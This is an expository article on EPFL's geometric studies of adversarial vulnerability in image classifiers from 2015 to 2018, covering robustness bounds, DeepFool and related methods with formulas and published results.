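# EPFL's geometric studies of adversarial vulnerability in image classifiers, 2015–2018, and what became of them

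## Classifiers, decision boundaries and the puzzle of 2013–2014

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as the digits 0 to 9 or a thousand kinds of object. Since the early 2010s the most accurate classifiers have been deep neural networks, which pass the picture through many layers of simple arithmetic and learn their parameters from labelled pictures. In 2013 researchers reported that they could make such a network return the wrong label by adding a specially computed change too small for a person to notice. Researchers call the change an adversarial perturbation and the altered picture an adversarial example.

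Between 2015 and 2018, the signal processing laboratory LTS4 at EPFL, the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, studied this failure geometrically. Its members measured how far a picture lies from the nearest point where the label changes, worked out the directions in which such points lie, and examined the shape of the surface they form. Their work responded to two earlier papers, one from 2013 and one from 2014.

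### Images as points, labels as regions

Each picture in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, has 28 by 28 grey pixels, so it is a list of 784 brightness values. It is also a point in a space of 784 dimensions, just as a pair of numbers is a point on a sheet of paper. Colour pictures need three values per pixel, so a 32 by 32 photograph from CIFAR-10 (ten classes) is a point in 3,072 dimensions, and a 224 by 224 photograph from ImageNet (a thousand classes in its usual form) is a point in 150,528. A perturbation is a list of the same length, added to the picture value by value.

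A classifier computes a score $f_k(x)$ for each class $k$ from the image $x$ and assigns the label with the highest score, $\hat{k}(x) = \arg\max_k f_k(x)$. The points that share a label form a classification region. In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) describe the border between two neighbouring regions $i$ and $j$ as the set where $F(x) = f_i(x) - f_j(x)$ equals zero. The classifier's decision boundary consists of the points where its two highest scores are equal, so a small step can change the label. The boundary has one dimension fewer than the space around it, so it is a line on a sheet of paper, a surface in a room, and a 783-dimensional surface in the 784-dimensional space of MNIST images.

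The gradient $\nabla F(x)$ gives the rate at which $F$ changes as each pixel value changes, and it points in the direction in which $F$ rises fastest. Since $F$ stays at zero along the boundary, the gradient there is perpendicular to the boundary, and its direction is called the normal vector. The minimal adversarial perturbation of $x$ is the shortest $r$ for which $\hat{k}(x+r) \neq \hat{k}(x)$. Its length is the distance from $x$ to the decision boundary. The shortest path to a smooth surface meets it at a right angle, so the perturbation points along the normal vector at the point where it reaches the boundary. Anyone who has the network's parameters can compute gradients efficiently with backpropagation, the same routine used in training.

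"Shortest" depends on how one measures length. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, $\|r\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i r_i^2}$, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, $\|r\|_\infty = \max_i |r_i|$. The two can differ greatly in high dimensions. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) gives an average ImageNet picture an ℓ2 norm of about 50,000 and an ℓ∞ norm of about 250. Shifting every value in a 224 by 224 colour picture by 10 brightness steps out of 255 produces a perturbation with an ℓ∞ norm of 10 and an ℓ2 norm of about 3,900, some 8% of the average picture's. Changing a single value by 250 brings the ℓ∞ norm close to its maximum of 255, but the ℓ2 norm is then only half a percent of the picture's.

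In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) compared classifiers by their relative robustness, which is the ℓ2 norm of an image's minimal adversarial perturbation divided by the ℓ2 norm of the image, averaged over a test set. A value of 0.01 means that, on average, a perturbation with one hundredth of the image's norm is enough to change the label.

### The discovery of 2013

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, set out to find, for a given picture $x$ and a wrong label $l$ of their choice, the smallest perturbation that makes the network answer $l$:

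$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{k}(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^n .$$

The second condition keeps every pixel value between 0 (black) and 1 (white). For a neural network, this problem cannot be solved exactly in reasonable time. The paper therefore minimised a weighted sum, $c|r| + \text{loss}(x+r, l)$, in which the loss is small when the network gives $l$ a high score, and searched for a weight $c$ at which the network labelled the resulting image $l$. It used L-BFGS, a standard gradient-based optimiser.

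It worked on every sample they tried, for several networks trained on MNIST, for AlexNet (the ImageNet network of 2012), and for a network of about a billion parameters trained on YouTube images. In one set of pictures, AlexNet labelled a range of objects "ostrich" after the change. The average distortion across 64 such examples was 0.0065, which is less than two steps on a 255-step brightness scale. Distortion here means the root-mean-square change per pixel value, which is the ℓ2 norm of the change divided by $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of pixel values.

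On MNIST, two networks with two hidden layers and test errors of about 1.6% took average distortions of 0.058 and 0.065 to fool. Linear classifiers took between 0.062 and 0.14, but the most robust of them, at 0.14, had a test error of 20%. Linear classifiers therefore shared the weakness of deep networks, a fact that mattered a year later.

The paper then compared these perturbations with random noise. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the whole range from black to white, made the digits hard for a person to read, but the classifier still labelled 51% of them correctly. With computed perturbations of about 0.06, accuracy was 0%. That result was guaranteed, because the search runs until the label changes. The difference in size is more informative, since the random noise was about sixteen times as large and still caused fewer errors.

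Szegedy and colleagues also found that perturbations computed against one network can work on another, which is called transfer. They split the 60,000 MNIST training pictures into two halves and trained networks on each. They then perturbed test pictures until a network trained on the first half got all of them wrong. A network of the same design trained on the second half got 5.9% of these pictures wrong, against 2.4% under Gaussian noise of nearly the same size. This small effect grew to 43% when they enlarged the perturbations from about 0.06 to 0.1 without changing their direction, while Gaussian noise of that size produced 2.8%. A differently shaped network trained on the first half got 98% of the enlarged examples wrong. Transfer from the second half to the first was weaker, with error rates of 27% for the network of the same design and 50% for the differently shaped one.

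A natural geometric reading is that the networks' boundaries lie in similar directions from a picture but at somewhat different distances, so a perturbation that barely crosses one boundary usually falls short of the next. Szegedy and colleagues instead suggested that adversarial examples occupy pockets of very low probability, which random sampling almost never hits but which are dense, like the rational numbers among the reals, so that one lies near virtually every picture. They also computed, for each layer of AlexNet, an upper bound on how much the layer can magnify a change in its input. The eight bounds ranged from 2.75 to 11, and multiplied together they allow a magnification of nearly 800,000. They noted that small bounds would have ruled out adversarial examples, but large ones do not prove that they exist.

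### The fast gradient sign method and the argument from linearity

A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the slow search with a single step. Let $J(\theta, x, y)$ be the cost that training minimises, for a network with parameters $\theta$, a picture $x$ and its correct label $y$. Their fast gradient sign method adds

$$\eta = \epsilon \, \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right).$$

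The perturbation moves every pixel value up or down by exactly $\epsilon$, in whichever direction raises the loss. It therefore has an ℓ∞ norm of $\epsilon$ and an ℓ2 norm of $\epsilon\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of pixel values. Finding it takes one gradient computation.

With $\epsilon = 0.25$ on MNIST, a linear softmax classifier misclassified 99.9% of the perturbed digits. A maxout network (a deep network whose units each output the largest of several linear functions) misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its errors. On CIFAR-10, with $\epsilon = 0.1$, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15%. These perturbations are larger than the minimum needed to cause errors. The MNIST value is a quarter of the brightness range, about four times the distortion that Szegedy and colleagues needed on the same dataset. Goodfellow and colleagues defended it by arguing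 that MNIST pixels are in effect either ink or paper, so people can still read the altered digits easily. On ImageNet, they changed GoogLeNet's label for a photograph with an $\epsilon$ of 0.007, equivalent to the smallest step of an 8-bit pixel.

They took the success of such a crude step as evidence for their account of the cause. A purely linear score $w^\top x$ has one weight per pixel value, and a perturbation $\eta$ changes it by $w^\top \eta$. If each pixel moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction of the sign of its weight, every term of that sum is positive, and the score changes by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ the number of dimensions. The perturbation's ℓ∞ norm stays at $\epsilon$ however large the picture is, but the change in score grows in proportion to $n$.

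Random noise does not add up in this way, because its expected product with any fixed vector of weights is zero. If each pixel moves by $\epsilon$ with a random sign and all the weights have magnitude $m$, the terms mostly cancel, leaving a typical change of $\epsilon m \sqrt{n}$. The chosen perturbation is $\sqrt{n}$ times as effective as the random one, which is a factor of 28 for MNIST, 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for an ImageNet picture.

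The argument could fail in the step from $w^\top x$ to a deep network, which is not linear. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that engineers build networks from nearly linear parts because such networks are easier to train, and that even S-shaped sigmoid units mostly operate in the nearly straight part of their curve. As evidence, they moved one digit along the gradient sign direction and found that the class scores were visibly piecewise linear in $\epsilon$, and that the digit was misclassified over a wide range of $\epsilon$ rather than in small pockets. They explained transfer in the same way. A perturbation needs only a positive dot product with the gradient of the cost, so it can work on any network whose gradient points in roughly the same direction, and networks trained on the same task learn similar weights. When a maxout network and a linear softmax classifier both mislabelled an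 adversarial example made for the maxout network, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. For the maxout network and a radial basis function network, whose scores fall with distance from a central point, the figure was 54.3%.

They also trained a larger maxout network on fast gradient sign examples recomputed as it learned (adversarial training). Its error on such examples fell to 17.9%, though it was still very confident in the mistakes it made. Training with random noise of the same maximum size per pixel gave almost no protection against these examples, and the error stayed at 86.2% and 90.4% for the two kinds of noise they tried.

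The linear account was simple and productive, but its literal form has not held up. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) gives an exact count of the linear pieces that a network's function crosses between two inputs. An image and the version of it perturbed by the fast gradient sign method lay on different pieces, and the path between them crossed more pieces than a path in a random direction. The two points therefore do not share one linear piece, but the function could still be nearly linear between them, since many short pieces can together run nearly straight.

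### What remained to explain

By the end of 2014, there were two conflicting accounts of adversarial vulnerability. One was that networks were so irregular that pockets of error lay everywhere, and the other was that they were too regular. Both had to explain why a network that keeps its label under strong random noise loses it under a far smaller, deliberately chosen perturbation. The small perturbation works because the decision boundary is close to the image, yet random noise seldom crosses that boundary.

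The cancellation argument answers this question for a linear classifier, but for a deep network the answer depends on the shape of the decision boundary near real images, which nobody had measured. The fast gradient sign method gives the error rate at a preset $\epsilon$, not the distance to the boundary, and the 2013 search was too slow for large collections of images. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) addressed the question with proofs and attributed the vulnerability to classifiers that are too inflexible for their task. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extended the comparison with random noise to nonlinear classifiers, under a condition on how sharply the boundary bends. Goodfellow and colleagues had also observed that the direction of a perturbation matters more than the particular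 image. This raised the possibility that a single perturbation could fool a classifier on most images, which EPFL researchers confirmed in 2016.

### The laboratory and its papers

Pascal Frossard leads LTS4, a laboratory in EPFL's Electrical Engineering Institute. C4DT's *DeepFool*, an online entry on the algorithm and the laboratory, lists the group's fields as image processing, machine learning and graph signal processing (the analysis of data on networks). The papers reflect this background, treating a classifier as a function on a high-dimensional space, and have little to do with computer security.

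Alhussein Fawzi and Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli shared first authorship of most of the papers. Frossard's slides for a talk at Google in Zurich, *Robustness of classifiers* (2017), list Moosavi-Dezfooli at EPFL, Alhussein Fawzi at both EPFL and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and Omar Fawzi, who worked on the first paper and on universal perturbations, at ENS Lyon. By February 2018 Alhussein Fawzi was at DeepMind, the affiliation given in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018). Stefano Soatto of UCLA joined for two papers in 2017, the study of classification regions and *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, which *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) lists under the names of all five researchers. The last paper of the series, *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi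 and colleagues, 2018), turned the geometry into a training method.

| First posted | Paper | Authors | Subject |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2015 | *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* | Fawzi and colleagues | Limits on the robustness of linear and quadratic classifiers |
| November 2015 | *DeepFool* | Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues | An algorithm that estimates the distance to the decision boundary |
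| August 2016 | *Robustness of classifiers: from adversarial to random noise* | Fawzi and colleagues | Random, semi-random and worst-case noise |
| October 2016 | *Universal adversarial perturbations* | Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues | One perturbation for most images |
| May 2017 | *Classification regions of deep neural networks* | Fawzi and colleagues | Connected regions and the curvature of their boundaries |
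| 2017 | *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* | Moosavi-Dezfooli, A. Fawzi, O. Fawzi, Frossard and Soatto | Why universal perturbations exist |
| November 2018 | *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* | Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues | Lower curvature as a defence |

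## 2015: limits for linear and quadratic classifiers

In the first paper of the EPFL series, posted in February 2015, Fawzi and colleagues asked how robust any classifier of a given type can be to adversarial perturbations, however it is trained. An experiment on one network cannot answer this, because a better-trained network of the same type might have resisted the perturbations. They answered the question for linear and quadratic classifiers, which are simple enough to allow proofs. A linear classifier's score is a weighted sum of pixel values, and a quadratic classifier's score is a weighted sum of products of two pixel values.

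### Robustness and error

The theory covers tasks with two classes, 1 and −1. The classifier computes a score $f(x)$, whose sign is the predicted label. Its risk $R(f)$ is the probability that this label is wrong. Its robustness $\rho_{\text{adv}}(f)$ is the average ℓ2 distance from an image to the decision boundary. Unlike relative robustness, this distance is not divided by the norm of the image.

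The robustness measure $\rho_{\text{adv}}$ does not depend on the correct labels, so a classifier that gives every picture the same label is perfectly robust but useless. The interesting question is whether a classifier can combine low risk with high robustness.

To show that the two can come apart, Fawzi and colleagues invented a small task. Each picture is a square of $d$ pixels containing one line, which is vertical in class 1 and horizontal in class −1. There is also a second, much fainter clue: every pixel is brighter by a small amount $a$ in the vertical pictures and darker by $a$ in the horizontal ones. The line adds $\sqrt{d}$ to the total brightness whichever way it runs, so the total is $\sqrt{d} + da$ in one class and $\sqrt{d} - da$ in the other. The linear classifier

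$$f_{\text{lin}}(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \sum_i x_i - 1$$

therefore returns $\sqrt{d}\,a$ for every vertical picture and $-\sqrt{d}\,a$ for every horizontal one, and it makes no errors.

The linear classifier's weight vector has length 1, so the absolute value of the score equals the distance to the decision boundary, and $\rho_{\text{adv}}(f_{\text{lin}}) = \sqrt{d}\,a$. For pictures of 5 by 5 pixels with $a = 0.02$, this distance is 0.1, or about 4% of a picture's norm. The smallest perturbation that changes the label of a picture with a vertical line subtracts 0.02 from every pixel. The line remains clearly visible, but the label changes because the classifier uses only the overall brightness.

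A quadratic classifier can use the line itself. For pictures of four pixels, with $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the left column and $x_3$ and $x_4$ in the right, Fawzi and colleagues gave

$$f_{\text{quad}}(x) = x_1x_2 + x_3x_4 - x_1x_3 - x_2x_4 ,$$

which adds the products within columns and subtracts the products within rows. It returns 1 for vertical lines and −1 for horizontal ones, whatever the value of $a$. Its robustness is $1/\sqrt{2}$, about 0.71, against 0.1 for the linear classifier on the same pictures with $a = 0.05$. To change its label for a line in the left column, one can take 0.5 from the bottom left pixel and add 0.5 to the top right one. The result is halfway between a vertical and a horizontal line, and a person would hesitate over it too.

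Both classifiers have zero risk, but one is seven times as robust as the other. Fawzi and colleagues concluded that, among classifiers with similar error rates, robustness measures the strength of the concept a classifier has learned.

### The bounds

A general limit requires some link between scores and distances, since multiplying a score by a thousand changes no label and moves no boundary. Fawzi and colleagues assumed that there are constants $\tau > 0$ and $0 < \gamma \le 1$ such that the distance from any picture $x$ to the boundary is at most $\tau |f(x)|^\gamma$. A picture with a small score must then lie close to the boundary. Under this assumption they proved that

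$$\rho_{\text{adv}}(f) \le 4^{1-\gamma}\, \tau \left( p_1 \mathbb{E}_1[f(x)] - p_{-1} \mathbb{E}_{-1}[f(x)] + 2\|f\|_\infty R(f) \right)^\gamma ,$$

where $p_1$ and $p_{-1}$ are the shares of the two classes, $\mathbb{E}_1$ and $\mathbb{E}_{-1}$ are averages over each class, and $\|f\|_\infty$ is the largest size the score can reach on pictures whose norm is at most some maximum $M$.

The proof sorts the pictures into four groups, by true class and by assigned label, and replaces each distance with its limit $\tau|f(x)|^\gamma$. It then uses two standard inequalities to move the exponent outside the averages and merge the four groups into one expression, which introduces the factor $4^{1-\gamma}$. The quantity left inside the brackets is the average size of the score. If the classifier makes no errors, this average equals the difference between the two class terms, because scores are positive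 throughout class 1 and negative throughout class −1. Each misclassified picture enters the difference with the wrong sign, and the term with $R(f)$ bounds the resulting correction.

For a linear classifier $f(x) = w^\top x + b$, the distance to the boundary is exactly $|f(x)|/\|w\|_2$, so $\tau = 1/\|w\|_2$ and $\gamma = 1$. The average score of a class is also the score of its average picture. Two average pictures that lie close together must receive similar scores, and the bound becomes

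$$\rho_{\text{adv}}(f) \le \left\| p_1 \mathbb{E}_1[x] - p_{-1} \mathbb{E}_{-1}[x] \right\|_2 + M\left( |p_1 - p_{-1}| + 4R(f) \right).$$

With equal classes and $b = 0$, the bound tightens to $\tfrac{1}{2}\|\mathbb{E}_1[x] - \mathbb{E}_{-1}[x]\|_2 + 2MR(f)$. Fawzi and colleagues call the distance between the class means the distinguishability of the task for linear classifiers. This distance depends only on the data, so when it is small, every linear classifier with few errors is fragile, however it is trained. In the line task, the class means differ by $2a$ at every pixel, so they are $2\sqrt{d}\,a$ apart. An error-free linear classifier can therefore have a robustness of at most $\sqrt{d}\,a$. Since $f_{\text{lin}}$ reaches that value, it is the most robust error-free linear classifier for the task.

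The class means of photographs tend to be close together because objects appear at many positions, angles and sizes, and averaging over these variations blurs the differences between classes.

Quadratic classifiers have the form $f(x) = x^\top A x$, with a symmetric matrix $A$. Fawzi and colleagues required $A$ to have both positive and negative eigenvalues, and the largest and smallest to differ in size by at most a factor $K$, which excludes classifiers heavily biased towards one class. To bring a positive score down to zero, it is enough to move along the eigenvector with the most negative eigenvalue $\lambda$ by a distance of $\sqrt{f(x)/|\lambda|}$, so here $\gamma = 1/2$. The bound is

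$$\rho_{\text{adv}}(f) \le 2\sqrt{K \left\| p_1 C_1 - p_{-1} C_{-1} \right\|_* + 2MK R(f)} .$$

The matrices $C_1$ and $C_{-1}$ hold the second-order moments of the two classes, meaning the average product of every pair of pixel values, and $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. The distance between these matrices takes over the role of the distance between the means. (The proof contains a slip: the last term needs $M^2$ in place of $M$ when pictures can have norms above 1. It makes no difference when the risk is zero, or in the paper's experiments, which use pictures of norm 1.)

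Two classes can have nearly the same mean and still differ in how their pixels vary together. In the line task with four pixels, the means are only $4a$ apart, but the moment matrices are $2 + 8a$ apart, which stays above 2 however faint the brightness clue becomes.

Fawzi and colleagues also proved that linear classifiers are more robust to random noise than to adversarial perturbations by a factor proportional to $\sqrt{d}$. In the line task with 2,500 pixels, the factor is at least 15. The laboratory extended the result to nonlinear classifiers in 2016.

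### Tests on digits and photographs

Fawzi and colleagues then trained support vector machines, which place the boundary as far as they can from the nearest training examples, on two real tasks. The first was telling 4s from 5s in MNIST, with every digit shifted by up to three pixels, and the second was telling airplanes from automobiles in CIFAR-10. They scaled all pictures to norm 1. The classifiers ranged from linear ones to radial basis function (RBF) machines, whose boundaries can bend more sharply as a width parameter $\sigma^2$ shrinks. For comparison, they used the average distance from a training picture to the nearest one of the other class.

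| Classifier | Digits: test error | Digits: robustness | Photographs: test error | Photographs: robustness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 7.0% | 0.08 | 21.3% | 0.04 |
| Polynomial, degree 2 | 1% | 0.19 | 15.3% | 0.03 |
| Polynomial, degree 3 | 0.6% | 0.24 | 15% | 0.04 |
| RBF, $\sigma^2 = 1$ | 1.1% | 0.16 | 16% | 0.04 |
| RBF, $\sigma^2 = 0.1$ | 0.5% | 0.32 | 13.1% | 0.06 |
| Distance to the other class | | 0.72 | | 0.39 |

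On the digits, the more flexible classifiers were both more accurate and more robust, and the most flexible was four times as robust as the linear one. This pattern almost disappeared on the photographs, where the quadratic classifier was slightly less robust than the linear one. Every classifier changed its label when a photograph was moved less than a sixth of the distance to the other class. The robustness figures may be too high, because the search does not always find the shortest perturbation.

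The bounds only partly explain these results. For an error-free linear classifier, the limit would be 0.14 on the digits and 0.06 on the photographs, not far above the measured 0.08 and 0.04. But the trained linear classifiers misclassified 4.8% and 14.5% of their training pictures, and the term $4MR(f)$ adds 0.19 and 0.58 to the bound. On the photographs, this raises the general form of the bound above 0.39, the distance to the other class, so it no longer constrains anything.

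For error-free quadratic classifiers, the upper bound on robustness is 1.4 on the digits and 0.87 on the photographs. Any error-free classifier must change its label somewhere between a picture and the nearest picture of the other class, so its robustness cannot exceed 0.72 on the digits or 0.39 on the photographs. The quadratic bound is looser than this limit in both tasks. It does not rule out robust quadratic classifiers, but it is not evidence that they exist.

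### Low flexibility as the cause

Based on the bounds and experiments, Fawzi and colleagues hypothesized that classifiers in general are unstable because they are not flexible enough for the difficulty of the task. A rigid classifier that cannot represent the feature people rely on, such as the direction of a line, can still reach high accuracy by using a faint statistical clue, but a small perturbation is enough to reverse that clue.

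The hypothesis contradicts the first explanation proposed for adversarial vulnerability. In *Fundamental limits on adversarial robustness*, a shorter workshop version of the work, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) read Szegedy and colleagues as attributing the vulnerability to the high nonlinearity of neural networks. If complexity were the cause, simple classifiers should be robust, but the linear bound proves that on many tasks they cannot be.

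The EPFL work is closer to that of Goodfellow and colleagues. The workshop version describes its results as going "in the same direction" as their linearity argument, since both trace the weakness to classifiers that are too simple. The longer paper omits this remark and presents low flexibility as a separate explanation. The linearity argument depends on the classifier and the number of pixels but not on the data. In the EPFL account, a linear classifier can be adequate for a task whose class means lie far apart, and it becomes fragile only when the task requires more than a flat boundary can provide.

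Deep networks are difficult to explain with this hypothesis because they are far more flexible than any classifier in the theorems, yet still fragile. Fawzi and colleagues allowed that a nonlinear classifier may be fragile either because its family is still too rigid or because the training method failed to find a robust member of that family. The second explanation is plausible, since ordinary training optimizes only for accuracy. But allowing both explanations makes the hypothesis difficult to test, because almost any fragile network is compatible with it.

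The paper's evidence on networks is mixed. In the 2017 journal version, Fawzi and colleagues compared convolutional networks with one, two and three layers on CIFAR-10, stopping training early where necessary so that all three had an error of about 35%. The second layer increased relative robustness considerably, but the third added little. Widening a one-layer network from 10 to 100 feature maps (one per filter) had almost no effect, although a wider network is also more flexible in the ordinary sense. VGG-16 and VGG-19, two ImageNet networks from 2014 with 16 and 19 layers, both had a relative robustness of 0.003.

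The journal version also makes a weaker claim than an earlier version, which had suggested that adversarial examples are harder to find for more flexible classifiers. The journal version suggests only that flexible families may contain robust classifiers where no accurate linear classifier is robust. The theorems give upper bounds on robustness, so a higher bound for quadratic classifiers does not mean that every quadratic classifier is more robust than every linear one.

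The last layer of a deep network is usually linear, but the linear bound still does not carry over to the whole network. The bound limits how far the last layer's inputs must move, and those inputs are features computed by earlier layers. A small change in the features may require a large change in the pixels, or the reverse, so distances in one space do not reliably indicate distances in the other.

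The general bound could in principle cover deep networks. Many of them compute piecewise linear functions, and mathematicians had already proved that such functions satisfy the assumption linking scores to distances, with $\gamma = 1$. But calculating the bound for a particular network requires its constant $\tau$, and Fawzi and colleagues left open the problem of how to find it. The later bounds that hold for every classifier, published from 2018, rely on assumptions about the data instead.

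### Rotations, shifts and scalings

The laboratory also studied changes that a moving camera could produce. Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Manitest*, searched for the smallest combination of shift, rotation and scaling that changes a picture's label. All transformed versions of a picture form a curved surface in pixel space, and the size of a transformation is the length of the shortest path along that surface from the original picture to the transformed one, divided by the original's norm. The algorithm searches a grid of transformations outwards from the original picture, nearest first, and stops when the label changes. A classifier's robustness score is the average size of the transformations found this way. On MNIST, the score was 0.6 for a linear support vector machine and 1.5 for a small convolutional network, and on CIFAR-10 scores rose with each added layer. Adding transformed digits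 to the training set raised the score of a support vector machine with an RBF kernel by about 50%, above that of the convolutional network trained without them. The search time grows exponentially with the number of transformation parameters, so Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017), in *Geometric robustness of deep networks*, introduced ManiFool, which follows the gradient of the classifier's output while staying on the surface. For combined shifts, rotations and scalings of MNIST digits, ManiFool took 3.1 seconds per picture, compared with 29.5 for Manitest, and found transformations almost as small (1.26 against 1.25 on average). It was fast enough for ImageNet networks, and within both the VGG and the ResNet families the deeper networks tolerated larger transformations. ManiFool could also be used for adversarial training. One extra pass over CIFAR-10 pictures it had transformed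 raised the score of an 18-layer ResNet from 1.13 to 1.78, compared with 1.55 for random transformations of similar size.

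## 2015 onwards: DeepFool and the distance to the boundary

The theorems of early 2015 did not cover deep networks, so researchers had to measure how far an image lies from a deep network's decision boundary. In November 2015 Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues published DeepFool, an algorithm that estimates this distance in a few steps. It treats the network as linear near the image, solves the linear problem exactly, moves to the solution and repeats the process from there.

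### Two classes

A linear classifier with the score $f(x) = w^\top x + b$ has a flat boundary, called a hyperplane, that is perpendicular to $w$. As in the bounds of early 2015, an image $x_0$ lies at a distance of $|f(x_0)|/\|w\|_2$ from it, so the minimal perturbation is

$$r_* = -\frac{f(x_0)}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w .$$

A deep network has no single weight vector, but near a given point its gradient does the same job. DeepFool replaces the network around the current point $x_i$ with the linear approximation $f(x_i) + \nabla f(x_i)^\top r$ and steps to the nearest place where this approximation is zero:

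$$r_i = -\frac{f(x_i)}{\|\nabla f(x_i)\|_2^2}\, \nabla f(x_i), \qquad x_{i+1} = x_i + r_i .$$

It then computes a new gradient and repeats until the label changes. The estimated minimal perturbation is the sum of all the steps.

DeepFool can overestimate the distance to the boundary even in a simple case. Let $f(x) = 4 - \|x\|_2^2$ in the plane, so that the boundary is a circle of radius 2, and let the starting point be $(1, 0)$, one unit from the circle. The score there is 3 and the gradient is $(-2, 0)$, which gives a step of length $3/2 = 1.5$. The step ends at $(2.5, 0)$, where the score is −2.25. The label has changed, so DeepFool stops, with a perturbation 50% longer than necessary. The step is in the right direction but too long, because the score falls faster and faster on the way out, while the linear approximation assumes a constant rate. The score $2 - \|x\|_2$ has the same boundary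 but falls at a constant rate, so DeepFool would land on the circle in one step from the same point. The result therefore depends on how the scores change between the image and the boundary, as well as on where the boundary lies.

The opposite error occurs when the score flattens out on the way to the boundary. If $f(x) = \|x\|_2^2 - 4$ and the starting point is $(4, 0)$, outside the circle, the first three steps move it to 2.5, 2.05 and 2.0006 on the horizontal axis. The point gets closer to the circle but never crosses it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that DeepFool often converges to a point on the boundary, so they multiplied the final perturbation by 1.02 to push the image across.

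In one dimension, the procedure is Newton's method for finding a zero of a function. With many pixels, there is one equation with thousands of unknowns, and the corresponding technique is the normal flow method, an established tool of numerical optimisation. Newton's method does not necessarily find the nearest zero, and DeepFool has the same limitation. Each step is the shortest way to the current approximation of the boundary, but several such steps may not add up to the shortest way from the original image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues stated that the algorithm is greedy and is not guaranteed to find a minimal perturbation. They relied on the observation that the perturbations it finds are very small.

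### Many classes and other norms

A classifier with many classes has a possible boundary with each rival class. Let $\hat{k}$ be the label of the original image. For every other class $k$, DeepFool computes the score difference $f'_k = f_k(x_i) - f_{\hat{k}}(x_i)$ and the gradient difference $w'_k = \nabla f_k(x_i) - \nabla f_{\hat{k}}(x_i)$. The linear approximation puts the boundary with class $k$ at a distance of $|f'_k|/\|w'_k\|_2$. DeepFool picks the class $l$ for which this distance is smallest and takes the step

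$$r_i = \frac{|f'_l|}{\|w'_l\|_2^2}\, w'_l .$$

The nearest boundary is not always the one with the class that has the second-highest score. For example, two classes might score 4 and 3 below the winning class, with gradient differences of $(3, 4)$ and $(0, 2)$. These vectors have lengths 5 and 2, so the distances to the boundaries are $4/5 = 0.8$ and $3/2 = 1.5$. The second class has the higher score, but the boundary with the first is only about half as far away. The step to that boundary is $(0.48, 0.64)$, which closes the gap by raising the first class's score relative to the winner's by $3 \times 0.48 + 4 \times 0.64 = 4$.

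This choice gives the true minimal perturbation for a linear classifier, because the region of each label is a polyhedron and the shortest way out is through the nearest face. For a network, DeepFool builds a new polyhedron at every step, and the nearest face may belong to a different class than before. It also needs a separate gradient for every rival class, which takes a lot of computation when there are a thousand classes. The version of DeepFool in the CleverHans library therefore lets the user limit the number of classes it tests, according to *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2016).

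The same derivation works for other measures of size. For the ℓ∞ norm, the distance to each linearised boundary becomes $|f'_k|/\|w'_k\|_1$, where $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries, and the step becomes

$$r_i = \frac{|f'_l|}{\|w'_l\|_1}\, \text{sign}(w'_l) .$$

In the example, the distance to the first rival's boundary is now $4/7$, about 0.57, and both coordinates move by that amount. Like the fast gradient sign method, this step changes every pixel value by the same amount, but DeepFool computes the amount for each image and can adjust the perturbation with further steps.

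### The measurements of 2015

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used six networks to compare DeepFool with the fast gradient sign method and the 2013 search method of Szegedy and colleagues. The networks included LeNet, a small convolutional network, and CaffeNet, a variant of AlexNet. The table gives each method's estimate of relative robustness, with the time per image in brackets. A smaller value means the method found shorter perturbations and so came closer to the true distance.

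| Network | Test error | DeepFool | Fast gradient sign | Search of 2013 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LeNet (MNIST) | 1% | 0.20 (110 ms) | 1.0 (20 ms) | 0.25 (over 4 s) |
| Fully connected (MNIST) | 1.7% | 0.11 (50 ms) | 0.39 (10 ms) | 0.12 (over 2 s) |
| Network in Network (CIFAR-10) | 11.5% | 0.023 (1,100 ms) | 0.12 (180 ms) | 0.024 (over 50 s) |
| LeNet (CIFAR-10) | 22.6% | 0.030 (220 ms) | 0.13 (50 ms) | 0.039 (over 7 s) |
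| CaffeNet (ImageNet) | 42.6% | 0.0027 (510 ms) | 0.035 (50 ms) | |
| GoogLeNet (ImageNet) | 31.3% | 0.0019 (800 ms) | 0.047 (80 ms) | |

DeepFool usually needed fewer than three steps. Its perturbations were only 4% to 23% shorter than those of the 2013 search, but it was more than thirty times as fast. That speed made it practical to test ImageNet networks, and the last two rows show the first measurements of this kind on networks of that size. On average, a perturbation with about 1/370 of the image's norm changed CaffeNet's label, and one with about 1/530 changed GoogLeNet's.

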